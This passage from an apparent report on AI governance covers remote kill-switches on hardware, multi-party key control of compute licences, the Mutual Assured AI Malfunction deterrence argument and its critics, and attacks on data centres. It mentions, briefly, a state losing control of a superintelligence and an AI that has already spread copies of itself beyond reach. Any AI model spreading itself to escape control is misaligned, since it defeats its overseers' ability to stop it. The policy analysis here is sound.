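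Misuse by the lawful holder is at least as worrying. In 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery worth about $5 million from a John Deere dealer in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Somebody locked the machines remotely, and they were useless by the time they reached Chechnya. Farmers elsewhere could reasonably ask who else could lock a tractor, even if most people would applaud this case. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off the email of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the service within days. A government that ran its hospitals or its army on licensed chips would be exposed to the same kind of decision, with far more serious consequences.

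Sastry and colleagues list threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power among the risks of controlling compute. They say they disagree among themselves about which mechanisms would be desirable. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, reviewing the controls regularly, and using them only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance.

They also discuss giving several parties joint control. Suppose that five countries each hold a signing key and a licence needs any three signatures. A thief would have to steal three keys to forge a licence. Three governments could switch off another country's chips by refusing to sign, but two could not, because the other three could still renew the licences. Joint control removes the single point of failure and makes abuse harder, but it would require the United States, which currently has most of the compute,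 to give up a power it could keep for itself.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States that can't control a rival's chips might threaten to disable them. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an agreement against large training runs. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, put forward a version that needs no treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their subject is superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The argument has five steps:

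1. A state that built a superintelligence and kept control of it could dominate every other state.
2. A state that built one and lost control of it would endanger everyone.
3. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect.
4. They have the means, because AI projects are easy to sabotage and very hard to protect.
5. Knowing this, no state will make a dash for superintelligence.

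Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Staff could still betray the project, and hackers could still reach it. Rivals could escalate from spying to secret sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues say this describes the current situation, and they think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

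"Superintelligence Strategy" says the stand-off between rival states would have to be managed. Each side should make clear what it would do and when, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Inspections, perhaps by AI programs that report only whether a site obeys the rules, would help to separate dangerous projects from ordinary chatbots. The paper also mentions shared off-switches. It advises building large data centres far from cities, so that attacks on them endanger fewer people, but Colossus 2, the largest, is in a city of more than 600,000.

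Critics doubt that such a stand-off would stay calm. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that the threat of sabotage invites military escalation and could grow more dangerous as security improved, because missiles would be the only remaining threat to AI projects that could resist hacking and spying. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that mutual sabotage may come about by default but would be stable only if each side could see and disrupt what the other was doing.

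The first of those conditions is in doubt. Satellite images can show a gigawatt site but not what it is computing, and better algorithms may eventually allow a dangerous project to fit in an ordinary-looking building. A state could then miss the dangerous project, or attack a site that was only serving customers.

Step 5 has another weakness, which follows partly from Hendrycks and colleagues' own argument. They expect that in a race, officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI to avoid falling behind. Leaders willing to take that risk might also risk being sabotaged, especially if they thought they were months from success.

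Sabotage of nuclear programmes has had mixed results. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites as precedents Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear research, the cyberattacks on Iran's programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Germany never built a bomb, but Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and North Korea now has dozens of warheads. None of these targets could retaliate on anything like the scale that China or the United States could.

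A country's own laws cannot stop a dangerous project abroad. If the government there refuses to stop it, outsiders have no court to go to, but the threat of sabotage might change that government's mind. The threat would help less against an AI that had already spread, because the attacker would need to know where every copy was.

### Data centres under attack

Armed forces have already hit data centres, though not to stop an AI. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Banks and other businesses in the region lost services. Amazon advised customers to move their work to data centres in other parts of the world.

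These attacks confirm that a large data centre is an easy target for cheap weapons. They also show that a strike need not stop an organisation whose data is stored elsewhere. Early in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, a Russian cruise missile hit a Ukrainian government data centre. About a week before the invasion, Ukraine's parliament had changed the law to let officials store public records on commercial servers, including servers abroad. The government moved its data to sites across Europe and kept working.
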